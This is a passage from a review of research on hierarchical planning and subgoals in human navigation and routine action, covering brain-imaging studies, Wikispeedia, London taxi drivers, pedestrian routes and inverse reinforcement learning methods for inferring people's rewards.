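People therefore seem to have planned in terms of lines, but the researchers had taught them to. During training, changing lines took an extra key press and a one-second wait, so people may have hesitated because they had learned to expect extra work at each change. In the network experiments, by contrast, people learned clusters that nobody had pointed out.

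In the scanner, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, rose with the number of line changes left and with doubling back, but not with the number of stations. Activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, rose with all three. Balaguer and colleagues later write that the premotor signal did not depend on the number of stations, but in their results it did. These measurements came from ordinary stations where people kept going in the same direction, so switching keys can't explain them. Premotor activity dropped after a line change, but not after people passed through an interchange without changing lines.

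A third region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, became more active as fewer stations remained, but its activity showed no sign of varying with the number of lines. A person following a hierarchical plan may therefore also keep track of how many stations remain before the goal.

The dorsomedial signal may instead reflect difficulty, since this region often responds when a choice is difficult, and a trip with more changes may be harder to work out again at each station. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate holding a plan in mind from re-planning along the way. They also looked at activity when each journey's start and destination appeared, which is when people would first have made a plan, and found that it did not clearly follow any of the distances. But each person made only about 89 journeys, compared with about 490 key presses, so they could easily have missed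 a real effect.

### Coffee and tea without units for subtasks

The pattern of activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex also differed between lines, although people had to remember which line they were on. Botvinick and Plaut (2004) had shown in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* that a system can keep track of such context without labels, so this difference does not establish that the brain has something like a separate label for each line.

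Most earlier models of routine action had a unit for each subtask. A "make coffee" unit would switch on an "add sugar" unit, which would switch on "pick up the spoon". Botvinick and Plaut instead trained a recurrent neural network, in which the pattern of activity at one step feeds into the next. Its inputs described the object a simulated person was looking at and the object they were holding, and its output was the next action. The network had 50 hidden units between input and output, and the researchers assigned none of them to a subtask. During training, an algorithm compared the network's action at each step with the correct one and adjusted the connections to reduce the error. After 20,000 passes through the examples, the network made coffee (37 actions in one version) and tea (20 actions) without a mistake in 300 test runs.

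Adding sugar from a packet involves the same objects and actions for coffee and tea, so the network had to keep track of which drink it was making. While it added sugar, its hidden units went through nearly the same series of patterns for both drinks, but the whole series was slightly shifted between them. That shift was enough for the network to produce the right action after adding the sugar.

Botvinick and Plaut also describe a waiter whose three regular customers take their coffee with no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single "add sugar" unit can't vary the amount, and having a separate unit for each customer doesn't capture how much the routines have in common. A retrained network made all three coffees correctly and used very similar patterns for the steps the routines shared.

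The researchers simulated distraction by adding random noise to the activity carried from one step to the next. The noise can blur the small difference in activity between making tea and making coffee, and the simulated person then carries on with the wrong drink. People's slips also tend to come where two routines diverge. In one diary entry that Botvinick and Plaut quote, someone was walking through the back porch to get the car but stopped to put on gardening clothes. A neighbour could reasonably have concluded that this person wanted to garden.

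In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) defended the older view that goals and stored subtasks help cause behaviour and are not just a convenient way of describing it. Goals are most useful when circumstances change. If a friend has already put sugar in the tea, someone whose goal is sweet tea can skip that step, whereas someone who has only learned the usual order of actions may add sugar again. In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the simulation they criticised for basic features of the theory behind it.

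### Measuring the drink-making sequence in the brain

Researchers have since compared networks of this kind with brain activity. The network in *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* (Foinikianaki, Ikink and colleagues, 2025) had 15 hidden units and four additional goal units, one for each sequence it could carry out. To simulate the effect of reward, the researchers set a sequence's goal unit to 1 if the sequence was rewarded and to 0 if it was not. The trained network produced the correct action every time in rewarded sequences and about 80% of the time in unrewarded ones.

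Fifty people did a matching task in a scanner. They played baristas who made coffee or tea, and only one drink earned them a one-euro tip. Each drink needed two ingredients, which people could add in either order, so there were four sequences. Each sequence had six steps, starting with a cue that named the drink, giving 24 states in all. After the cue, the pictures on the screen were the same for every sequence, so people had to remember which drink they were making and what they had already added.

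Foinikianaki and colleagues compared the distances between activity patterns in the network and in the brain, because hidden units can't be matched one by one with brain tissue. For example, the network's pattern for the cue might be 2 units from its pattern for adding water and 4 from its pattern for stirring, with the last two 3 apart. If the same distances in a patch of brain are 10, 18 and 11, the rank correlation is 1, because the order is the same even though the scale is different. With 24 states there are 276 such distances. The researchers calculated them for a small sphere around every point in the brain and looked for the places where they best matched the network's.

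The largest area that matched the network was centred on the anterior cingulate cortex, as predicted. However, only 36 of the 276 distances are between the same step in two different sequences. The other 240 are between different steps, which also differ in the pictures on the screen and in the time since the cue. A brain area whose activity reflected only the step number could therefore match the network fairly well. Visual areas also matched it, but less strongly.

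The match also can't settle the dispute over goals. Foinikianaki and colleagues describe a 2018 study that compared activity in a network with no goal units to brain activity in people making coffee and tea, and the largest matching area was again in the anterior cingulate.

When people could earn a reward, they made 95% of drinks correctly, compared with 92% otherwise, and responded about 20 milliseconds faster. Reward also made the activity patterns in the anterior cingulate more distinct from each other, but mainly by separating the first step from some of the later ones. Based on the network, the researchers had expected more distinct patterns across the whole sequence. At the first step, people learned which drink to make, and so whether they could earn a tip. Foinikianaki and colleagues suggest that learning a tip was available produced a positive reward prediction error, which then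 motivated people through the rest of the sequence. Reward may therefore have changed how people reacted to the cue, with little effect on the plan that followed.

People whose performance improved more with reward also showed a larger increase in distinctness (a correlation of 0.39). Foinikianaki and colleagues argue that the pattern of activity matters more than its overall amount, but across all six steps the amount predicted performance just as well (0.40). The pattern predicted performance better only in an exploratory analysis of the first step (0.63 against 0.51).

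### Evidence on explicit goals since 2004

The clearest support for the network without goal units comes from an experiment on slips, in which Botvinick and Bylsma repeatedly interrupted people who were making coffee. They predicted from the network that an interruption partway through a subtask would cause more slips than one at its end, and the results confirmed this. The test is useful because a model that stores the current drink in a separate unit does not obviously explain the difference.

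People can easily change a routine, which is evidence for explicit goals. In two experiments reported in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted familiar procedures to new circumstances, and their choice of action depended on more than which steps had usually gone together. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* likewise criticises the 2004 network because it can't account for goal-directed behaviour and learns in an implausible way. The proposed replacement still spreads task knowledge over many units, but it learns from reward.

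The two sides now disagree less. The 2025 network has goal units that fill part of the role Cooper and Shallice gave to goals, but it still has no units for subtasks. The network got most actions right even when its goal units were set to zero, so much of its knowledge of the sequence must be stored elsewhere. No brain recording has yet shown that people's goals and subtasks are separate in this way. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, 74% of the neurons recorded in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice responded to how far the animal had progressed towards a reward, across different tasks. That suggests a general signal for progress, which a system could use with or without explicit subgoals.

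### From the back of the frontal lobe to the front

A related proposal is that different areas of the frontal lobe handle different levels of a hierarchy. Frank and Badre (2012), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, built on evidence that areas further forward control behaviour at a more abstract level. They modelled a task in which people learned which of three buttons to press for each of 18 pictures. In one set of pictures, the colour of a box determined whether the shape inside it or its orientation mattered. People who noticed this needed only six rules, three for each colour, instead of 18. In the model, a forward area holds the colour in memory and controls which feature the area behind it uses to choose a button.

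Badre and Nee (2018), in *Frontal Cortex and the Hierarchical Control of Behavior*, reviewed the evidence again and rejected a single scale of abstraction running from back to front, proposing several interacting frontal networks instead. Badre (2024), in *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?*, still finds strong evidence that function changes from back to front, partly from an analysis of 14,371 brain-imaging studies. But he places the top of the hierarchy in the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex, because this region influences areas both in front of it and behind it. According to *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, most of the evidence suggests that the frontmost area is at the top, though studies of connections between areas disagree.

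The subway experiment doesn't fit the original proposal well either. The number of line changes, the more abstract measure, affected activity towards the back of the frontal cortex. Activity in an area further forward tracked only the number of stations, and only when the analysis left out the other distances. A rule about which feature matters may be a different kind of thing from a stage in a journey. Alexander and Brown (2018), in *Frontal cortex function as derived from hierarchical predictive coding*, reproduced many of the back-to-front findings with a model made of a stack of similar modules, each of which learns to predict the errors of the one below. The frontal cortex could therefore be organised from back to front without storing more abstract goals further forward.

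### What matters for predicting behaviour

To predict where the woman with the letter will walk, an observer doesn't need to know which frontal area is at the top of the hierarchy or which area best matches the drink-making network, because her route would be the same either way. The effect of reward on accuracy does matter, because it means that β can rise with the stakes, but this effect can be observed without a scanner.

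The dispute over explicit goals matters in some situations. On an ordinary errand, a model with options can describe the woman's behaviour even if nothing in her brain corresponds to an option. But if she learns on the way that the post office has closed, only a model with an explicit goal explains why she would turn back. Another difficulty, illustrated by the waiter's coffees, is that a standard option has one fixed policy, while people may carry out the same routine differently depending on its purpose.

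The model needs to account for slips whichever side is right. If the route to the post office starts the same way as her route home, the woman may absent-mindedly turn toward home where the two routes split. An observer should treat that turn as only weak evidence that she would rather be at home, and weaker still if she was distracted just before it.

The subway results bear on how to measure planning effort. An observer who counted only stations would treat two six-station routes as equally easy to plan, and might conclude that a traveller who chose the one with fewer changes likes the red line. Counting changes would let the observer explain the choice by easier planning instead. But Balaguer and colleagues measured how long people hesitated on the way to a destination, so their experiment can't show whether anyone would choose a longer route to avoid a change.

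## Records of navigation outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, people had to learn a small, invented network before they could plan in it. A value learner will mostly observe people in places they have known for years, which are far too big to search exhaustively. Researchers have studied how people find their way in large, real networks: the links of Wikipedia, the streets of London, and the streets of Boston and San Francisco.

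### Clicking from one article to another

In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one random Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game has about 4,000 articles and 120,000 links, and players see only the links on the current page. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, analysed more than 30,000 completed games from about 9,400 IP addresses. They knew what each player was looking for, which ordinary browsing records would not show.

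One player got from the article on the dik-dik, a small antelope, to the one on Albert Einstein by way of water, the electron and quantum mechanics. The player may have chosen water only as a route from zoology to physics, since its article is a hub, meaning that it links to many other articles.

This was typical. In games that needed at least three clicks, the starting article had about 30 links on average, and the first click took players to an article with 80 to 100. After that, each article tended to have slightly fewer links than the last and to be closer to the target in wording and subject. The shortest routes, calculated by computer, also went through a well-connected article after the first click, but it had about 20 fewer links than the one chosen by players who finished in three clicks. Players therefore favoured well-connected articles more than a short route required.

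West and Leskovec also tried to distinguish the links people clicked from links nobody had clicked, using only an article's number of links and how close its subject was to the target's. The number of links mattered more at first, and closeness of subject from the second or third click onwards. Predictions using both measures were right about 90% of the time for the first click, but only 55% to 65% for later ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People therefore jump to a hub quite predictably, but narrowing by subject predicts individual clicks rather poorly.

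It is less clear that the hub is a subgoal. A player might click on Africa because they plan to go on to Europe, Germany and Einstein, or just because an article with so many links probably has a useful one. We also can't tell from the game records whether players choose hubs for their number of links or for their betweenness centrality, because Wikipedia articles that are high on one tend to be high on the other. In the laboratory, betweenness centrality predicted subgoals much better than the number of links did.

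Near the end of a game, players usually approached the target through articles in its own subject category. They wasted more clicks than average in these games, and fewer than average in games where they took the most popular route through several categories. West and Leskovec see this as a trade-off between simplicity and efficiency. But some players may not have known that a quicker route existed, in which case they weren't making a trade-off.

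Players often missed a direct link to the target, apparently because they did not expect to find it in a long article. West and Leskovec discovered this when they trained a program to guess a player's target from the first few clicks. They had expected a missed direct link to be strong evidence against a candidate target, but training gave it almost no weight. After three clicks, the program could pick the true target over a random alternative 80% of the time. It weighed the evidence differently at each click, so an early visit to a hub did not have to count as interest in the hub's subject. (Other researchers have since used Wikispeedia to test an algorithm that models people's subgoals.)

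These results come from successful games. The median player needed four clicks, not counting clicks they took back, where three would have been enough. But players gave up on 54% of all games, and those who gave up may have chosen worse hubs or had no plan at all.

### Taxi drivers calling out a route

Licensed London taxi drivers know their network much better than Wikispeedia players know theirs. According to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, their training often lasts four years and covers more than 25,000 streets. In their exams they have to "call out a run", which means naming every street and turn between two places from memory.

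Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, asked 43 drivers to call out routes street by street, ignoring congestion, and timed their pauses. The drivers, who had about 20 years' experience on average, called out 354 routes of about 11 streets each. They typically thought in silence for about 14 seconds before starting, then paused for an average of 1.8 seconds between streets.

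London's neighbourhoods have no sharp edges, so the researchers needed to know which streets drivers regard as boundaries. They used the results of an earlier study, Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues' *What determines a boundary for navigating a complex street network* (2022), in which drivers marked the boundaries. The drivers agreed well about Soho and Mayfair but much less about other areas.

In the fitted model, drivers paused about 8% less before naming a boundary street. They paused about 14% longer before a turn, 9% longer before a main road, and 1% longer for each street still to come. Griesbauer and colleagues suggest that drivers had already chosen the boundary streets during the silence and so recalled them faster.

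The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The published 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to fit the reported p-values, and appear to span only one standard error on each side. If so, the true reduction for boundary streets could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. In the subway experiment, people responded more slowly where lines met, and researchers took that as evidence of hierarchical planning too. Griesbauer and colleagues explain the difference by noting that subway interchanges also offer more choices, whereas a London street can be a boundary without offering more. This explanation is reasonable, but if hierarchical planning can make people either faster or slower at a boundary, we need some other way to tell when they made the decision.

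The small effect of the number of remaining streets has a similar problem. Griesbauer and colleagues argue that drivers who searched through possible sequences of streets would pause much longer at the start of a 30-street route than at the start of a 3-street one, and the drivers didn't. But the drivers could have searched during the silence, which this analysis left out.

A second study did include the silence. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (2025), Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and colleagues concluded that drivers first decide what to do at the most complex points of a route, even if these are far from the start, a strategy the researchers call precaching. The Champalimaud Foundation's *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (2025) explains the reasoning. If drivers used the silence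 to plan street by street, they would have the first few streets ready and would slow down later in the route, but their pauses did not follow this pattern.

The first study suggests that drivers begin planning with the edges of neighbourhoods, and the second that they begin with the hardest junctions, wherever those are. Researchers could compare these accounts by looking at easy stretches of boundary streets and at hard junctions in the middle of a neighbourhood. The longer pauses before main roads do not fit easily with precaching, because Griesbauer and colleagues attribute them to the many routes that lead on from a main road. If they are right, drivers were still making some complicated decisions as they spoke.

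The studies also probably use the same recordings, since both report 43 drivers and 315 silent periods, so they don't count as independent evidence. Their accounts of whether the silence helps seem to conflict. Daniel McNamee, an author of both, told the Champalimaud Foundation that drivers who first think a route through offline can then call it out much faster, but Griesbauer and colleagues found no link between the length of the silence and the later pauses.

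Drivers may also plan this way because their schools teach them to. Trainees stretch a cotton thread across a map from start to destination, then look for subgoals along it, often bridges, main roads or boundary streets. People without this training might plan differently.

A record of where a taxi went would show none of this, since two drivers could choose the same streets in a different order and then drive the same route. Asking drivers can help. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (Spiers and Maguire, 2008), taxi drivers navigated a simulated London and then described what they had been thinking. The drivers gave very detailed accounts, which eye-tracking data supported.

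### Walking towards the destination

Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, studied phone traces of about 550,000 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. People often took longer routes than necessary, and they tended to take a different route from A to B than from B to A.

The researchers explain both findings with a rule that involves no subgoals. Each route gets a score:

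score = Σ |θᵢ| lᵢ

Here lᵢ is the length of street i in metres, and θᵢ is the angle in radians between that street and a straight line to the destination. A street that points straight at the destination adds nothing to the score, however long it is. Walkers prefer the route with the lowest score, though random errors in judging each street can change their choice.

Imagine that the post office is 600 metres due east of the woman's office. She can walk 60 metres north up a side street and then take a road that runs straight to the post office. Or she can take the café's street, which veers slightly south for 605 metres, and then walk 80 metres north. The side street is at a right angle to her destination, or 1.57 radians, so that route scores 60 × 1.57 = 94. The café's street is only 0.13 radians off course and scores 80. On the way back, the angles are different:

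| Route | Length | Score going | Score returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 663 m | 94 | 60 |
| Café | 685 m | 80 | 126 |

She therefore goes by the café and comes back by the side street. Passing the café adds 22 metres to her walk, although she has no interest in it and isn't using it to plan.

Bongiorno and colleagues compared this rule with one in which people try to minimise distance but misjudge the length of each street. That rule ranks routes the same way in both directions, so it can't explain why people return by a different route. It also fits the walks in Boston only if people misjudge a street's length by a factor of two or more about half the time. The direction rule better explained 68% of walks between places 150 metres apart, but only 53% of walks between places a kilometre apart.

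Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into finding a short route when the walk is longer. Subgoals could produce the same decline. Someone who splits a long walk at a landmark would head for the landmark first, so the direction of the final destination would predict their route poorly. Neither model included subgoals, so the comparison can't show whether walkers used them.

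The rule may not save much thought either, because the fitted model scores whole routes, and finding the lowest-scoring route takes about as much searching as finding the shortest one. In MIT's *How the brain navigates cities*, Carlo Ratti, the study's senior author, calls the rule very simple to compute, which would be true for someone who just picked the best-aligned street at each corner.

The researchers also did not know who lived in the city, why people were walking, or which streets were steep, and a hill could easily make someone choose a different way back. They treated any pause of more than five minutes as the end of a walk. If the woman stopped for coffee, her errand would appear in the data as two walks, one to the café and one to the post office.

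### Different knowledge, same route

Some of the differences between these three groups may come from how much they knew. A Wikispeedia player who doesn't know which links exist has good reason to go to a hub, because it links to many other pages. A taxi driver already knows the streets and can start with the hard part of the route. The walkers could have been anyone from lifelong residents to tourists. An observer who learned from Wikispeedia that people head for hubs might predict an expert's route badly.

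Habit is also more likely to matter for the walkers. The game gave players their destinations and the researchers gave drivers theirs, while many of the walkers were probably on trips they made every week. If someone takes the same route every day, a year of their data may mostly reflect a choice they made once.

In any of these records, a person may have taken a route because they were heading for a subgoal, were following a habit, liked a particular street, or didn't know a better way. More trips in the same direction may not show which reason applies.

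An observer could learn more from the woman's walk back to the office. If she returns by the side street, she knows it exists, so she probably didn't go by the café out of ignorance. She probably isn't especially fond of the café's street either, since that would be a reason to take it both ways. But she might still use the café as a subgoal on the way out, follow a different habit in each direction, or take whichever street points more directly towards her destination.

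## Tests of reward inference that models a person's subgoals

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A driver always goes to the supermarket by a road that runs past her workplace. This route has a cost of 6, and a shorter one has a cost of 4. An observer wants to know whether she is indifferent to the longer road or enjoys it by 3 units, which would lower its cost to 3. With β = 1, a flat model gives the long route these probabilities:

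Indifferent: e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.119

Enjoys it: e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.731

One trip therefore favours enjoyment by a ratio of 0.731 / 0.119, or about 6. If the trips are independent, five trips favour it by a ratio of about 8,700. An observer who started with even odds would be 99.99% confident that she enjoys the road.

Now suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the short route was never in her option set, perhaps because she learned the way to work first and never looked for another road. In that case she always takes the long route, whether she enjoys it or not. The probability of five long trips becomes:

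Indifferent: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.119⁵ = 0.70001

Enjoys it: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.731⁵ = 0.763

The ratio is now about 1.09, which raises the observer's probability from 50% to 52%. The exact chance of a missing route matters less than one might expect, since even a 10% chance would cut the ratio from 8,700 to about 2.9.

More long trips don't strengthen the evidence that she enjoys the long road. The ratio is 1.25 after one trip and falls with each further long trip, because each makes it more likely that she doesn't know the short route. But if she took the short route on her sixth trip, the observer would learn that she had known it when she chose the long road, and the ratio would rise to about 2,650.

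### Adding up the routines behind a route

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan built an early algorithm for this problem, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning. They considered a similar case, in which a driver finds it easier to reach a landmark by going to work first because she knows that road.

The observer sees only single moves. The same moves could come from a stored routine such as "drive to work" or from turns chosen one at a time, so the algorithm adds up every sequence of options that would have produced them:

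P(reward function | moves) ∝ P(reward function) × Σᵢ P(moves | sequence i) × P(sequence i | reward function)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each of which follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to options instead of single actions. A single move counts as an option that ends after one step. The expected reward of each option accounts for the person's future mistakes. This makes routines attractive, because a well-practised routine reliably gets the person to its end, whereas they could make a mistake at every turn if they chose each one separately.

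Suppose the driver in the illustration can take the short route, choose the long route turn by turn, or follow the long route as a routine. If she is indifferent, the last two options each have a probability of 0.107, so the algorithm gives the long route a probability of 0.213 instead of 0.119. Five trips then favour enjoyment by a factor of about 980 instead of 8,700. This factor is still far from 1.09 because Cundy and Filan assume that every single move is always available. Their algorithm can account for a habit of driving past work, but not for a driver who never thinks of the other road.

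They tested it on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The taxi collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. Each move costs 1, a delivery earns 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place costs 10. Up to five squares cost nothing to enter, perhaps because the driver enjoys them, and the observer has to work out which. There are 68,406 ways to choose up to five of the 25 squares. (The published figure of about 6.7 million seems to count the same squares again for every order in which they could be listed.)

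When the algorithm was given the driver's routines, it continued to assign a high probability to the true reward function as it processed more trips. A standard method that did not model routines assigned the true reward function a lower and lower probability. In a harder version, the algorithm was told only that the driver had up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03.

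The difference is large, but the trips came from simulated hierarchical planners that chose exactly as the algorithm's model specified, using routines from its candidate set. The result shows that leaving routines out of the model can prevent an algorithm from finding the right answer even with plenty of data. It doesn't show how well the algorithm would work with a real driver, who might forget a road, explore, or plan in a way that neither method includes.

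### Guessing what Wikispeedia players are looking for

Cundy and Filan also tested the algorithm on people's games of Wikispeedia, where players tend to go through well-connected articles. They modelled players as losing 1 for each click and gaining 20 for reaching the target. The modelled routines led to the articles that appeared most often in half of the games, starting with those on the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom, England and Earth. For the other half, the algorithm was given a player's first few clicks and had to pick the true target over a random article equally far from the player's current page.

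Routines raised the algorithm's average accuracy from 62% to 66%. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the margin over guessing grew by a third. The algorithm did about as well as a simple method that compared the articles' wording, but worse than West and Leskovec's program, which used features they had chosen by hand.

The best fit had about 150 routines. Cundy and Filan find this plausible because most players might be experts at reaching about that many topics. But they fitted one set of routines to all players at once, so 150 could also be the total across many players who each rely on a few articles that differ from player to player.

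It is also unclear whether routines explain the improvement. A flat model that made clicks on popular articles more likely might have done just as well, and Cundy and Filan did not test one. They also left out games in which players used the back button, which probably removed many of the plans that went wrong.

### The cost of considering every routine

The procedure lists every sequence of options that could have produced the observed moves, and the list grows exponentially with the number of moves. If any stretch of a route could be an option, 10 moves can be divided in 2⁹ = 512 ways and 20 moves in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways.

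Much of this computation looks avoidable. In their model, the probability of choosing an option depends only on where the person is at the time. An algorithm could therefore keep a running total for each point on the route, built from the totals at earlier points, instead of listing whole sequences. This would be quick, because a route of 20 moves contains only 210 stretches of consecutive moves.

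Not knowing the person's option set is a harder problem. With 16 possible destinations and no limit on the number of routines, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 option sets, and with 150 there are about 10⁴⁵. Cundy and Filan searched the taxi driver's possible routines by random sampling and acknowledged that this would not work for Wikispeedia. An observer would need good reasons from outside the data to rule out most option sets before starting.

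### Inferring subgoals from detours

People are good at working out subgoals from a few examples, so researchers have also tried to copy how they do it. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) showed 29 people the paths of workers in a warehouse. Each job had one or more lists of up to three items, and on each delivery a worker had to collect the items on one list. Workers could pick up extra items on their way, so passing an item did not prove that they needed it. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and worked out the lists.

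The researchers' model used two clues, detours and coincidences. Each step had a cost of 2 and β was 6, so a worker with no reason to leave the shortest path was exp(−24) times as likely to take a detour of two extra steps as to stay on it, or about one in 26 billion. In the model, a detour was therefore near-proof that the worker needed something there. As an example of a coincidence, if half of the shortest paths pass item 1, all eight will pass it by chance only once in 256 jobs.

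The model also assumed that a job has few lists. It grouped paths with the Chinese restaurant process, which Tomov and colleagues used to group places into regions. After seven paths from the same list, the eighth had a 0.2% prior chance of coming from a new list. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.64 for a version that treated each path separately and 0.50 for one that assumed workers wanted everything they passed.

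Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that watched a worker's first steps, guessed an item on the worker's list, and fetched it. With the full model, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the lists, even after seeing only a few earlier paths.

Fetching the item helps because the worker has to deliver it. Subgoals chosen to simplify planning are different. If a helper saw the woman with the letter heading for the café and brought her a coffee, the letter would be no closer to the post office. A model with the warehouse settings would readily make this mistake, because it can explain a detour only as something the person needs.

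### Detours that come from short plans

A detour can also mean that someone did not look far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Each time, the simulated person searches until a random budget runs out, averaging about 38 states with the researchers' usual settings, and then heads for a promising place the search found. The observer tracks many guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and extends a plan only when the person reaches its end or does something the plan did not include.

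In one game, a player has to unlock doors with single-use keys to reach one of three gems. A shortsighted player can use up a key on the wrong door and never reach the gem. Eight people watched ten such games and judged which gem the player wanted. The algorithm's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumed Boltzmann choices.

The standard method did badly when players turned back. It treated each step as a separate noisy choice, so it could attribute a player's return to a few random steps and still infer the old goal. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a person follows a plan once they have one, so turning back suggests that the plan has changed.

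The researchers also tested the algorithm on games played by five people. Three-quarters of the way through a game, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% of the time in a game where the goal was to spell one of five possible words from blocks. They did not report how the standard method did on these games, so it is hard to say how much the model of limited planning helped.

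The list of possible goals in the gem game included gems but not keys, so the algorithm could not have wrongly inferred that the player wanted a key for its own sake. This is the mistake a value learner most needs to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all goals as final and left out goals that serve other goals.

### Newer models of subgoals

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) summed over possible hidden plans for tasks with many levels of subgoals, such as making soup, which involves picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. If the cook also picked up a plate that no soup recipe called for, an earlier method would reject soup as the goal, whereas the new one only lowers the probability of soup. The new method also assumes that people tend to choose ways of breaking a task down that take less effort.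 It did better than the earlier method on two standard sets of planning problems, but those problems came with a complete list of the ways to do each task, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary kitchen.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a subgoal planner into a model of how people interpret animations in which two shapes push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. The planner picks subgoals such as getting hold of the blue circle. It scores each one by how likely it is to be the right next step, then subtracts λ times the estimated distance left to the goal. If the circle is out of sight, a shape with λ set to zero searches the largest hidden area first, while a shape with λ set to 0.05 looks nearby first, even though the circle is slightly less likely to be there.

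Two hundred people judged the shapes' goals and relationships in 100 animations. The model's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, and the alternatives all scored below 0.6. But the alternatives lacked the model's simulation of physics, and no version removed only the subgoals, so we can't tell how much the subgoals contributed. The shapes also seem to have been moved by the same kind of planner that the model uses to interpret them. Ying and colleagues had three people control shapes by hand to check that the animations looked lifelike, and those recordings would be a harder test of the model.

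A related model covers plans that depend on the body and on gravity, such as pulling out one block so that the blocks above it fall into place. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) report in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* that the model closely matched people's judgments about what a builder was trying to do.

A model can match observers' judgments and still be wrong about the person they observe. People identified the shapes' goals correctly only 78% of the time, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat all their mistakes. It would also reach the same conclusion as the stranger who sees the woman going into the café and decides that she likes it.

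### Showing an AI agent how to do a task

Subgoals may also help AI agents learn from demonstrations. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested a language model on 85 tasks in Google Slides. Some demonstrations were flat lists of clicks and keystrokes, and others grouped the same actions under subgoals such as "Open text box tool". On the 42 precisely described tasks, demonstrations made no reliable difference. Of the 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the model completed 33 with no demonstration, 37 with a flat one and 39 with a grouped one.

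The advantage of grouping over a flat list thus comes from two vague tasks, both of which the model had done every time without any demonstration. The flat list apparently confused it, and grouping the steps recovered most of the lost performance. On the six tasks that it could do only with a demonstration, the model succeeded with either format. Xing and colleagues also tested only one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the benefit may not carry over.

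The experiment measured whether the agent completed a task, not whether it learned what the person wanted. If the task was to make the title and subtitle consistent, any matching font size and weight counted as a success, even if the user wanted large letters and could have ended up with small ones.

### Reward inference on people's actual choices

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward inference on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated motorway. Standard methods assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. The paper's method learns one reward function for several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates which planner best describes the person at each moment. On the motorway, the planners added up rewards over 2.4 to 4.8 seconds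 and used a learned estimate of later rewards.

The table shows how often the person took the action that each method predicted was most likely, out of five possible actions, in situations left out of training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward inference with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |
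| Imitation with learned options | 36.3% | 17.2% |

Varying foresight clearly improved the predictions, but it changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards inferred by the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. Repeated runs of the new method on the same data correlated only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Much of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore come from randomness in training.

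The poor result for options is weak evidence against subgoals. In the driving task, imitation with options did worse than random guessing, which suggests that the training failed. People also had to react to traffic several times a second, so they had little opportunity for the kind of errand in which a subgoal would help.

An inferred reward function may reveal a goal that people's most frequent actions don't show. In six of ten kinds of situation, pedestrians stood still more often than they moved forward, but the inferred reward favoured moving forward in all ten. This makes sense because someone waiting at a kerb usually wants to cross. However, Kim and colleagues checked the inferred reward mainly against people's actions and another inferred reward, and the two rewards could agree even if both methods shared a mistake.

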